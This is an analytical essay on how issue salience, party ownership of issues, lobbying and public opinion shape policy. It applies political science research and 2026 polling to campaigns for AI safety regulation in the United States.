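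Adams, Merrill and Zur (2023), in *How much does issue salience matter?*, estimated how many votes a change in salience could move. They used surveys from the British elections of 2017 and 2019 and a version of the weighted voting model in which a voter scores a party as follows:

score = −β₁|v₁ − p₁| − β₂|v₂ − p₂| − β₃|v₃ − p₃| + V

Here v is the voter's position on an issue, p is the party's position, and β is the issue's salience. V covers everything else about the party, including its reputation for competence. The three issues were left–right ideology, European integration and redistribution. Adams and colleagues estimated the salience weights from how people had voted, then varied one weight at a time from half to double its estimated value.

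Changes of that size moved the parties' projected vote shares by up to about five points, which is enough to decide many elections. In 2019 the Liberal Democrats, who were close to the average voter on left–right ideology, rose from a projected 13.1% to 18.2% as voters gave ideology more weight. The governing Conservatives lost 2.2 points, because they had the best reputation apart from policy and so did better when policy mattered less. These are model projections, and they required a fourfold change in how much voters cared.

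### Being trusted and coming to mind

Pollsters usually measure ownership by asking which party people trust to do a better job on an issue. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, pointed out that this covers only half of the definition, because a party may also come to mind when people think of an issue even if they don't think it would do the best job.

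Researchers surveyed Belgian voters about the 2009 elections and asked which party they spontaneously thought of for each issue, even if they didn't like its position. In a large online panel in Flanders, 95% linked the environment to the Green party, but only 59% rated the Greens the most competent party on it, alone or tied with others.

The two kinds of ownership also affected votes differently. Being thought competent on an issue helped a party whether or not the voter cared about the issue, but being associated with it helped only among voters who called it important, by at most a few percentage points on average. A campaign that raises an issue's salience therefore helps the party people already associate with it, even if they doubt that party's competence.

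People tend to say that the party they like is the best at everything, which makes their answers about competence hard to interpret. In the Flemish panel, liking a party's ideas had a correlation of 0.68 with rating the party competent on an issue, but only 0.05 with associating the party with the issue. A poll that asks whom people trust on AI may therefore mostly measure which party they prefer.

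### What owners do with their issues

Egan's *Partisan Priorities* used forty years of American polls, laws and budgets to show that voters don't necessarily agree with a party's policies on the issues it owns. Finding a party to own AI safety may therefore not be a good way to get popular laws.

Egan studied "consensus issues", on which nearly everyone shares the goal, such as clean air, safe streets or better health. He compared three explanations for why a party owns such an issue: its policies are popular, it gets better results, or it gives the issue higher priority. Only the third held up. Voters did not particularly like the owners' policies, and crime, schools and other national conditions did not detectably improve when the owner was in power. But owners did pass more major laws and spend more money on their issues. When people say that a party handles an issue better, they seem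 to be recognising that it gives the issue higher priority.

Parties were also less responsive to public opinion on the issues they own than on others, because those issues attract the party's most committed activists. Taxes are Egan's main example. In April 2012, 72% of Americans wanted people who earned at least $1 million a year to pay at least 30% of their income in tax. House Republicans had just passed a budget that would cut the top rate from 35% to 25%. All but 6 of the 242 Republicans in the House had signed a pledge never to raise income tax rates. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the few Republicans who had not signed, lost his primary that May after the Club for Growth, an anti-tax group, spent an estimated $1.7 million against him.

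A party that owned AI safety would therefore probably pass more laws about it, but their content would depend on the party's activists. If those activists cared mainly about jobs or corporate power, the laws would focus on those issues, even if most voters wanted safety tests. Egan argues that ownership means little on divisive issues such as abortion, where no position improves a party's image with everyone, so the theory fits independent safety standards better than a ban on superintelligence.

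### How large parties respond to a newcomer's issue

New issues that large parties would rather not discuss often come from small parties or movements. *Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid, 2005) studied how large parties in 17 Western European countries dealt with green and radical right parties between 1970 and 2000. A large party can ignore the newcomer's issue, adopt its position or oppose it. Each response affects how much voters care about the issue and which party they connect with it.

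| Large party's response | Salience of the issue | Who owns it | Newcomer's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Falls | Little change | Fall |
| Adopt the newcomer's position | Rises | Moves towards the large party | Fall |
| Oppose the newcomer's position | Rises | Stays with the newcomer | Rise |

The British Greens won about 15% of the vote in the 1989 European election. The large parties then began to talk much more about the environment, and in the 1992 general election the Greens won about 0.5%. The party's collapse was not necessarily bad for the environment.

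AI risk campaigns don't need to win seats, so they should be glad if a large party takes over their issue. Being ignored is the worst outcome. Open opposition from a large party has mixed effects, because it brings attention but gives that party's supporters a reason to dislike the policy. Large parties can't fully control these outcomes, and The Loop's *How mainstream parties respond to the populist challenge* warns that no response is sure to work.

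### How climate became a Democratic issue and stalled

Democrats have owned the environment as an issue since the 1970s, but for a long time this did not stop Republicans from supporting environmental laws. George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1990 he signed a major clean air law that large majorities of both parties in Congress had voted for. In 1997 about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

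By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate that year, still supported capping emissions and letting companies trade permits to emit. In 2009 a bill to do this passed the House by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate gave up on it in 2010. That summer Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by more than two to one. By then Americans for Prosperity, a group founded with money from the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch, was asking candidates to sign a pledge to oppose climate laws that raised revenue.

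After that, the fate of climate laws such as the Inflation Reduction Act depended on which party was in power.

Democrats already owned the environment as an issue in 1990, so ownership alone doesn't explain the stalemate. The important change was that agreeing with Democrats on climate became dangerous for Republican politicians. Contributing factors included industry money, Democrat Al Gore's prominence as a climate campaigner, and a recession that made higher energy prices harder to defend, though their relative importance is unclear. For an AI campaign, the warning sign would be activists in one party starting to punish its politicians for supporting safety rules, which could happen while polls still showed broad agreement.

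### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls from the autumn of 2026 disagree about which party is ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a narrow Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Democrats had a clear lead in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Democrats also led in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026).

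| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, mid-September | 40% | 42% | 18% | Rothschild |
| Quinnipiac, late September | 42% | 29% | 29% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Navigator, early October | 32% | 23% | 44% | Navigator Research |

The Republican lead of 2 points was within the margin of error, but the 15-point gap between that result and Quinnipiac's is too large to be chance in polls of ordinary size. Almost the same share trusted Democrats on AI in both polls, while 42% trusted Republicans in the first and 29% in Quinnipiac's. One pollster reaching more Democrats doesn't explain the gap, because the two polls gave Democrats almost the same lead on the economy, 7 points and 6 points.

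Question wording may explain some of this, and so may the news, since President Trump was publicly attacking people who warned about AI around the time of the first poll. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey later that week, also shows a significant advantage for Democrats. Democrats probably did have a lead by the end of September.

Democrats lead on AI, but they don't seem to have lasting ownership of the issue. In a Quinnipiac University poll, they led by 13 points on AI and by 12 in the race for the House, so their lead on AI may only reflect their general popularity. The president was a Republican, and 52% disapproved of his handling of AI. In Navigator Research's poll, 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

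The lead would also shift few votes at AI's current salience. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. If all of them voted on AI alone and split in the same proportions as the people who named a party to Quinnipiac, Democrats would gain about 1.1 points on Republicans, compared with an even split. With the New York Times/Siena figures, Republicans would gain about 0.15 points. Neither party has much reason yet to build a national campaign around AI, although one point can matter in a close race.

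None of these polls included a question about which party people associate with AI. For many people it may be the Republicans, because Trump often talks about AI and appears with the heads of AI companies. If so, as the issue becomes more salient, voters could think of the Republicans more often without being any happier with the party's policy.

### What the parties said in 2026

Trump wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. At a summit with technology companies in the autumn, he argued that they should "self-regulate", and he signed an executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". The name could cause trouble for ControlAI, because voters who have picked it up might think that a ban on superintelligence would take away their chatbots. But 59% of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about the new name.

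Other Republicans have been more cautious than Trump, and Rothschild describes their views as more nuanced than his. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a long-standing critic of large technology companies, now criticizes AI companies too. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a plan to stop states from regulating AI, but the Republican-majority Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

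Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but had no common plan. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the best-known politicians on the party's left, proposed stopping construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards. Several Democratic governors had courted data centres for the jobs and tax revenue. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, for example, had welcomed a $20 billion investment by Amazon.

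Data centres were difficult for both parties. Trump couldn't attack them without attacking his own policy, so he tried to address the main complaint. In March 2026, technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the electricity their data centres need. Democrats could attack data centres more freely, but their own governors and some of the building unions that support the party wanted the work.

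In Meguid's terms, Trump opposed the campaigns' position, while Hawley and Sanders each adopted a version of it. The disagreement was within both parties rather than between them, as it was on climate in the early 1990s.

### What an unowned issue offers a campaign, and what it risks

A campaign can recruit supporters in both parties when neither party owns the issue. A Republican senator can support safety tests without seeming to join the other side, and a law that both parties voted for is more likely to survive a change of government. The parties may also compete for the issue. In Quinnipiac's survey, 71% of voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, so the first party to adopt such limits could benefit.

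The disadvantage of having no owner is that no party has to act on AI. Egan's evidence suggests that the party that owns an issue is the one that passes major laws and spends money on it. Until a party has a reputation to protect on AI, its leaders lose little by putting other bills first.

An unowned issue is also easy to take over. A campaign can spend years making people worry about AI, and a more skilful politician can then direct that worry at something else. Supporters might not object. One organiser of a volunteer group in Australia estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

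A campaign is probably best placed with a few committed champions in each party and a specific bill that they sponsor together. The champions would put in the effort that a party normally puts into an issue it owns, and the bill would make it harder for politicians to change the subject. This works only as long as politicians in both parties can support the bill without losing their next primary.

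### Leicht's case against raising salience

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that campaigners are wrong to want AI to become a leading political issue, writing that "high-salience AI politics is high-volatility AI policy". Many campaigners expect that once the public cares about AI, politicians will notice and policy will follow public opinion on AI. Leicht expects politicians to follow public opinion on everything else instead.

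His first reason is that people will know AI is important without knowing what it is doing. Benefits such as faster drug discovery or higher productivity are spread thinly and hard to trace to AI, while harms such as a local office closing are easier to see. Once people expect AI to take jobs, they will blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Leicht worries most about dangers such as cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI agents behaving unpredictably. These may give little warning before they do serious damage, so public concern won't rise steadily with the risk. Many of AI's critics also think it is a fraud, which makes them poor allies for anyone who thinks it is dangerously powerful.

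The second reason is that politicians attach a new issue to the message they already have. Sanders has spent decades campaigning against corporate power, so he treats AI as another example of it. Hawley fits AI into his existing criticism of large technology companies. An AI policy's success will then depend on whether the public accepts the connection and how angry people are about the older grievance, so inflation could affect an AI bill more than developments in AI do.

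Leicht wants to keep only some AI issues quiet. Some policies, such as large payments to workers who lose their jobs, will never pass without public pressure. Public attention is also effective for blocking policies. The plan to stop state AI laws failed because country musicians, people worried about extinction and populist conservatives all opposed it, and they didn't have to agree on anything else. That coalition has struggled since then because its members don't share a view of what the law should be.

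For issues that are bound to become prominent, he advises advocates to prepare good policies that suit the politicians likely to need them. For example, advocates who expect left-wing Democrats to demand a tax on AI use could persuade them in advance that a higher corporate tax would be just as popular and work better.

Leicht thinks that safety rules and treaties for the most advanced AI systems should stay out of public view for as long as possible. In these areas a slightly wrong policy may be worse than none. Heavy restrictions on releasing models, for instance, could lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed and that progress will come from experts and officials negotiating privately. Donors on both sides could help by encouraging politicians to talk about something else.

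Leicht's main example is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal. AI safety advocates helped interest the two politicians in the subject, which he admits sounds like success. But he calls the proposal "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea", with almost no chance of passing, and says even its supporters mostly defend it as a way to send a message. He thinks this wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, and that advocates should have prepared better proposals on workers and redistribution for it to adopt.

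The proposal is imprecise in the way he describes. It targets buildings, so a company could still train a more dangerous model in a data centre it already had, or in another country. And a firm that wanted to store hospital records might have to wait if its new building also ran AI. On the other hand, advanced AI does need enormous computing power, and a bill that can't pass may still make a milder one seem reasonable. One failed proposal is also weak evidence of what Congress would pass under real pressure.

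### Replies to Leicht

One objection is that private negotiations favour the companies, which have lobbyists, money and technical knowledge that officials depend on. Evidence from other industries also suggests that organised interests do better when the public isn't watching. Leicht answers that supporters of regulation are well funded, have good connections in Washington and bring workable ideas, unlike small charities taking on the tobacco industry. That is a fair description of the policy organisations, but it doesn't show that they can match companies that stand to lose billions of dollars.

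Another reply is that companies have no reason to compromise unless they fear something worse. Leicht largely agrees, and wants advocates to use the prospect of angry voters to get a deal before voters get angry. But somebody has to make that prospect believable, and if every advocate followed his advice to keep quiet, companies could reasonably wait. Leicht can answer that AI will become more prominent without any campaign, and the rise in Navigator Research's polling supports him. Companies may not lose from AI's greater prominence, though, since voters who care about AI could still be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

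Campaign organisers also argue that an organisation has to exist before attention arrives. Millions of people might want to act within days of a serious AI incident, and a group can't train local leaders or build relationships with legislators that quickly. A member of the European Parliament told campaigners in early 2026 that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. On this view, without an organisation already in place, the public will follow whichever politician speaks first rather than ask for something specific.

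This reply is compatible with much of Leicht's argument. He wants advocates to prepare proposals in advance. If AI will become salient anyway, the supporters whom the organisers want to train could defend a precise bill against a popular but careless one. They could also fail, or ask for a careless bill themselves. A demand simple enough for a mass movement, such as "pause", leaves out most of the details that Leicht worries about.

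The disagreement depends largely on how harmful an imprecise law would be. Suppose private negotiation has a 10% chance of producing a good law, worth 1 unit. Public pressure has a 40% chance of producing some law, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad law does h units of harm. The expected values are

private negotiation: 0.1
public pressure: 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × h) = 0.2 × (1 − h)

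If bad laws are useless but harmless, h is 0 and public pressure is worth twice as much as private negotiation. The two are equal if a bad law does half as much harm as a good one does good, and private negotiation is better if the harm is greater than that. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about politics may still disagree with Leicht. He accepts that someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely will prefer the gamble of public pressure, since she has less to lose from a bad law.

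### What evidence would decide between them

Polls already give some support to Leicht's claim about volatility. In Navigator Research's surveys, Americans went from disliking AI by 9 points in September 2026 to liking it by 1 point in October, and among Republicans the change was 16 points. Support for regulation has been much steadier, at 61% in Rasmussen Reports' March survey and 64% in September. Voters' feelings about AI may swing from month to month without changing what they want the government to do about it.

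American states would provide the best test of Leicht's claim about imprecise laws, because they consider many similar AI bills under different levels of public attention. Researchers could ask experts to rate how well each bill's rules fit its stated aim, without telling them where or when legislators wrote it. They could then compare bills from the same state before and after a local data centre dispute or an AI incident. If the later bills passed more often but got worse ratings, Leicht would be right about the trade-off. If the ratings stayed the same, raising salience would look like a much better strategy.

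Lobbying records could show whether companies compromise without pressure. Leicht's plan works best if companies expect more voters to pay attention and accept binding rules before that happens. If they make concessions only after voters rank AI higher in polls, or after a state passes a strict law, quiet negotiation depends on pressure from others.

To test the case for organising in advance, researchers would need to compare legislative districts. Before the next major incident, they could record which districts have an active group with a specific proposal, and match them with similar districts that have none. Afterwards, they could check whether legislators from the organised districts were more likely to support that proposal or backed the same popular bills as everyone else.

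## When salience changes policy, and when organised interests prevail

A politician can safely neglect a popular policy if hardly anyone will vote on it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, and 1% of them, or 3,000, choose a candidate purely by AI policy. If they split 80–20 in favour of regulation, the candidate who supports it gets 2,400 of their votes and her rival gets 600, so her position is worth a net 1,800 votes. If 5% of voters choose that way, the same split is worth 9,000. In general,

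net gain = N × s × (2a − 1)

N is the number of voters, s is the share who vote on the issue, and a is the share of those voters who agree with the candidate. A net 1,800 votes is 0.6% of the total, enough to decide only a very close race, while 9,000 votes is 3%.

As in the weighted voting model, the gain is zero unless the rival candidates differ on AI. The figures also assume that AI voters would otherwise have split evenly. If 60% of the 3,000 already planned to vote for the candidate's party, she starts 600 votes ahead among them and gains only another 1,200.

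A candidate's willingness to support a policy depends on the split among people who vote on the issue, which can differ from the split among the public. Opponents of gun permits, for example, were a minority but took more action than supporters. If the issue's voters split 40–60 against a policy that most people like, supporting it loses a candidate 600 votes when 1% of the electorate votes on the issue and 3,000 when 5% does. Raising salience equally on both sides would then make the candidate less willing to act.

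A rival candidate who sees that supporting regulation wins votes can support it too, and the district then gets a legislator who favours regulation whoever wins. So an issue can change policy without changing the result of any election.

### Opinion that nobody has aroused yet

Legislators also worry about voters who don't care about an issue yet. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the American political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators try to guess what inattentive voters would think if somebody drew their attention to a vote. To punish a legislator, voters have to notice an effect, connect it to a government action, and connect that action to the legislator's vote. A future opponent with an advertising budget can make both connections for them.

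Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will turn her vote on AI into a major issue, which would raise the share of AI voters from 1% to 5%. The expected value of supporting regulation is then 0.8 × 1,800 + 0.2 × 9,000, or 3,240 votes, although polls still show 1%. This kind of risk may help explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI. Few voters were thinking about the subject, but a rival could easily have run an advertisement accusing a senator of letting technology companies do as they liked to children. State governments also lobbied against the plan, so fear of voters was not the only possible reason.

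Arnold argues that legislators who want to defy public opinion try to make their part in a decision hard to trace. They can put an unpopular measure into a huge budget bill, or let a popular one die in committee without a recorded vote.

Politicians can also placate voters with tailored letters. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review of research for campaigners, describes an experiment in which political scientists sent all 100 US senators letters both for and against immigration. Fifty-six senators answered both. Senators were nearly twice as likely to mention something they had done for immigrants when the writer was pro-immigration. People shown a letter tailored to someone who disagreed with the senator were 34.5 percentage points less likely to identify the senator's position correctly than people shown an untailored letter. A campaign that counts friendly replies may therefore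 overestimate its support in Congress.

### How often policy matches opinion

Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed studies from major journals. Opinion had some effect on policy in about three quarters of the relationships tested. The effect was larger on salient issues, and it remained strong after allowing for the activities of political organisations and elites.

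That figure is probably too high for politics as a whole, because researchers need polls, and pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* used hundreds of issues from the American national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, instead of starting from existing survey questions. Across this wider range, public opinion had little or no relationship with policy. Burstein himself warned that the findings he reviewed generalise only to a limited extent.

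Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies on issues including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. States where more people supported a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched what the state's majority wanted only about half the time.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose 60% of people in one state and 80% in another support a law, and only the second state passes it. Policy has responded to opinion, since the state with more support has the law, but the majority in the first state still hasn't got what it wants. Lax and Phillips found that salience, term limits and how professional the legislature was were among the largest influences on how often policy matched the majority. Interest groups had more influence on whether the mismatches leaned left or right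 than on how many there were. Later research on seven immigration and health policies also suggests that salience matters, because the mismatch shrank somewhat between 2008 and 2014 while those issues became more salient.

Referendums make it possible to compare each legislator's vote with the vote in their district. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a public vote on a law that the legislature has just passed, so voters and legislators decide on the same text. Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators had voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. The data set covers 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states (Matsusaka 2024). Each of these laws had prompted an organised petition against it, so the result may not hold for laws that nobody noticed. In an earlier version of the study, legislators mostly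 followed their own views when these differed from their district's, and more media attention did not reliably change that. This is evidence against a strong claim that salience changes how legislators vote, at least among those already in office.

Research on climate policy is more encouraging for campaigners. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2020), in *The importance of salience*, split salience in American states into whether people saw climate change as a problem and how much attention they paid to it. States that scored high on both were more likely to adopt climate policies. But Democrats governed many of these states, and passing a climate law can draw attention to climate change, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference salience caused.

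Voters also sometimes follow politicians, which makes any match between opinion and policy harder to interpret. 50CAN describes an experiment in which state legislators sent constituents randomly varied letters, and researchers surveyed 1,047 of them before and after. Some constituents moved towards their legislator's position on subjects such as marijuana, even when the letter gave hardly any reasons for it.

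### The public as thermostat

Demand for a policy tends to fall once a government supplies some of it. Wlezien, who also criticised Gallup's question about the most important problem, set out this model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995):

R = P* − P

P* is how much policy people want, P is how much they think they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Voters respond like a thermostat, which turns off the heating when a room reaches the chosen temperature. They stop asking for more spending or regulation when they think there is enough, and they ask for less if P rises above P*.

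For example, the share of Americans in the General Social Survey who thought the country spent too little on defence fell from more than half in 1980 to about a quarter in 1983, while Ronald Reagan was rapidly increasing military spending. This drop could have happened without most people changing their minds about how strong the armed forces should be.

Suppose voters want AI rules with a strictness of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the current rules are at 2. They will ask for 6 more points. If Congress passes a law that raises strictness to 5, they will ask for only 3 more, and a campaign that wants 10 will find its supporters less eager than before. Campaigns therefore have reason to think carefully about the first law they accept.

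Voters respond to the policy they think they have. Suppose they want a law with a strictness of 8, and a president signs one with a strictness of 3 at a grand ceremony. If the ceremony leads voters to think the law is a 6, they will ask for 2 more instead of 5. Companies that expect regulation can therefore benefit from supporting a mild law early. Voters are less likely to make this mistake when they follow the issue closely. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien compared spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that governments and voters generally responded to each other more in the areas that voters cared about most.

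### Experiments on legislators

Statistics like these can't fully separate the effect of public opinion from other influences on a vote. Several researchers have avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators hear from the public.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special legislative session in 2008. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Among the others, the correlation between constituents' support and the legislator's vote was almost zero, according to 50CAN.

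This is good evidence that legislators can fail to follow public opinion simply because they don't know it, which fits ControlAI's emphasis on informing them. But these were spending proposals that few people had discussed, and legislators may already know what their constituents think about a famous dispute. A later reanalysis suggested that the information had also spread between legislators, which would have made its total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016) withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* for lack of evidence after finding a coding error.

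Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, tested whether emails from constituents affect how legislators vote. Supporters of a New Hampshire coalition for smoke-free workplaces emailed only legislators he had picked at random. Bergan (2023) reports in *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because only 120 legislators took part, according to 50CAN. If he divided them equally and about half voted yes, the margin of error for the difference would be roughly 18 points either way.

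The second experiment, conducted with Richard Cole in Michigan in 2011, concerned a bill against bullying in schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and, if they agreed to help, connected them to their legislator straight away. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each chosen legislator and none to the rest. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that getting calls made a legislator 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and that 65 calls had no more effect than 22.

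If Congress worked the same way, a campaign would do better to find twenty callers in every district than hundreds in a few. PauseAI's British organisers, who want a few hundred constituents in the right places, could be seeking more than they need. But members of Congress get far more messages than state legislators do, and Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and divisive issues, whereas bullying was neither publicised nor divisive.

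Sending large numbers of messages may also be becoming less effective. An email used to show that the sender had made some effort, but software now makes each extra one almost effortless to send. In a survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* found that the number of messages had no effect on how they responded to higher-salience issues, and a negative effect on lower-salience ones. That is a poor sign for ControlAI's hope of sending about 90 messages to each House member, unless the messages are clearly personal. Legislators also tend to think that people who disagree with them know less about the subject. Bergan and two colleagues found that citing a study in the message reduced this bias, with no detectable drawbacks.

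Experiments on lobbying and campaign donations give mixed results. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four experiments, conducted with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, likewise found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy, while contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial one. Donors do get better access, however. In an experiment described by 50CAN, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people, and senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the request said that these people were donors. Such meetings give donors a chance to influence a bill while its wording is still open, though they don't guarantee a vote.

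### Whose preferences count

The best-known evidence that ordinary people have little influence on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). It compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002 with the preferences of people on middle incomes, people richer than 90% of the country, and major interest groups, according to The Journalist's Resource. When all three were included in one statistical model, rich people and business groups had substantial influence, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". The political system also favoured the status quo. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. So 86% support for AI safety standards may not make a law likely.

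The claim about average citizens is weaker than it looks, because rich people and people on middle incomes usually want the same things. This leaves a statistical model with few cases from which to tell whose wishes mattered. Bashir (2015) ran the model on simulated data and found that it tended to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way in 53% of them, which is hard to distinguish from an even split with so few cases.

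Gilens and Page's result for business groups is less open to this objection. But it is an average across widely debated issues and issues that almost nobody had heard of, and there are good reasons to think that business does much better on the obscure ones.

### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on who can buy and control large companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules affect huge amounts of money, but they are technical and bore most voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes to their superior lobbying capacity and legislators' willingness to defer to them, not to campaign donations. An official Dutch committee on corporate governance seemed to have failed, but according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, it was a success for managers because they had shaped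 the agenda and kept their freedom of action.

*Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When voters are angry about an issue such as executive pay, a politician has a reason to learn about it and to stop deferring to the people who profit from it.

The rules for American accountants are a good test of salience because the same industry fought over much the same proposal twice within two years. In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, tried to stop firms from selling most consulting services to companies whose accounts they audited. He settled for weaker rules after accounting firms lobbied hard and many members of Congress supported them. Then Enron collapsed in December 2001, and WorldCom admitted an enormous accounting fraud the following June. In July 2002 Congress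 banned most of those services in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. The firms still had the same expertise, but legislators no longer dared to defer to them. Salience was not the only cause, because the scandals had also strengthened the argument for the ban.

Experiments that find weak effects of lobbying don't refute Culpepper, because they mostly measure legislators' public positions. Quiet politics happens earlier, when officials decide which bills to write and whom to ask for advice. The same limit applies to *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which found that lobbying modestly moved members of Congress towards their district's opinion. It used recorded votes on the environment, health care, immigration and trade, all of which get plenty of public attention.

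Evidence on large business campaigns fits his theory well. The political scientist Mark Smith studied well over two thousand issues and found that the US Chamber of Commerce tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to American Affairs. Issues that unite all of American business are often ones that voters notice.

This is also the strongest evidence against Leicht's advice to keep safety rules for advanced AI out of public view. Testing standards and computing thresholds are at least as technical as takeover law, and officials depend on AI companies for much of their knowledge of these subjects. Public attention can help even if it doesn't stay on the technical details, because it can be enough that legislators know voters are watching whether they give in to the companies.

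*Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles that extend Culpepper's work, points out that an issue's salience can change. People can raise it or keep it low, and companies sometimes raise it themselves. In pharmaceutical regulation in France, Japan and Britain, businesses have publicised disputes and so exposed independent agencies to pressure from politicians. In *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, Culpepper judged that quiet politics "seems alive and well" despite the recent growth of populism.

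### How salience and opposition interact

Campaigners often argue about whether low salience or industry opposition is the real obstacle. The vote calculation shows why both can be.

Suppose that if the candidate supports AI regulation, the industry pays for advertisements about another subject, such as her record on crime, and these move 1% of the remaining voters from her to her rival. Each voter who switches reduces her lead by two votes, because she loses one and her rival gains one.

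| Share who vote on AI | Gain from AI voters | Loss from advertisements | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 5,940 | −4,140 |
| 5% | 9,000 | 5,700 | +3,300 |

If 1% of voters choose by AI policy, the candidate gives in to the industry, but if 5% do, she supports regulation despite the industry's spending. The two effects are equal at about 3.2%. The effect of the advertisements is invented, and a richer industry could raise that threshold. But in this example, low salience and organised opposition both hold back regulation, since the candidate would support it even at 1% if the industry stopped spending. The opposition wins because salience is low, so evidence that companies are blocking a law doesn't show that salience is unimportant.

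### When the public was watching and opposition still won

Opponents can also win on a salient issue by changing what people think of the proposal. In September 1993, 59% of Americans told Gallup that they favoured President Clinton's plan for universal health insurance, and health care was one of the country's most prominent issues. Insurers paid for advertisements in which a couple called Harry and Louise worried about losing their choice of plan. Support had fallen to 40% by the following July, and Senate leaders gave up in September 1994, before either chamber had voted on the plan. The insurers were not solely responsible for its defeat, since the plan was also over 1,300 pages long and Democrats disagreed about it. Most people still wanted reform, but they had lost confidence in this version, and high salience meant that more of them heard the case against it.

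Companies can take the same approach in a referendum. A 2019 California law would have required Uber, Lyft and similar firms to treat many of their drivers as employees. The firms put Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot to exempt themselves. They spent about $200 million promoting it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won about 59% of the vote. Voters knew about the issue and decided it, but most of what they heard came from the companies' side.

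A determined minority can also use the rules of the legislature to block a popular bill. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook shooting, 54 senators voted to extend background checks on gun buyers, which about nine in ten Americans supported, but the bill needed 60 votes and failed.

A law passed under public pressure can be weakened once public attention fades. The Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 while anger about the financial crisis was still strong, left hundreds of rules for regulators to write. Banks had the staff to argue about every one of them, and few voters followed the arguments. The act also required stricter supervision of every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank and other banks lobbied for a higher limit, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion with votes from both parties. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023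 with about $209 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the weaker supervision that had followed the change.

The drink-driving laws of the 1980s lasted better, partly because they left much less to decide later. A police officer with a breath test could enforce a blood alcohol limit as soon as it took effect. A law requiring "adequate" safety tests for AI would be more like Dodd–Frank, since officials would have to define "adequate" and revise the definition as the technology changed, with the companies' experts taking part each time.

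## Is low salience what holds back action on AI risk?

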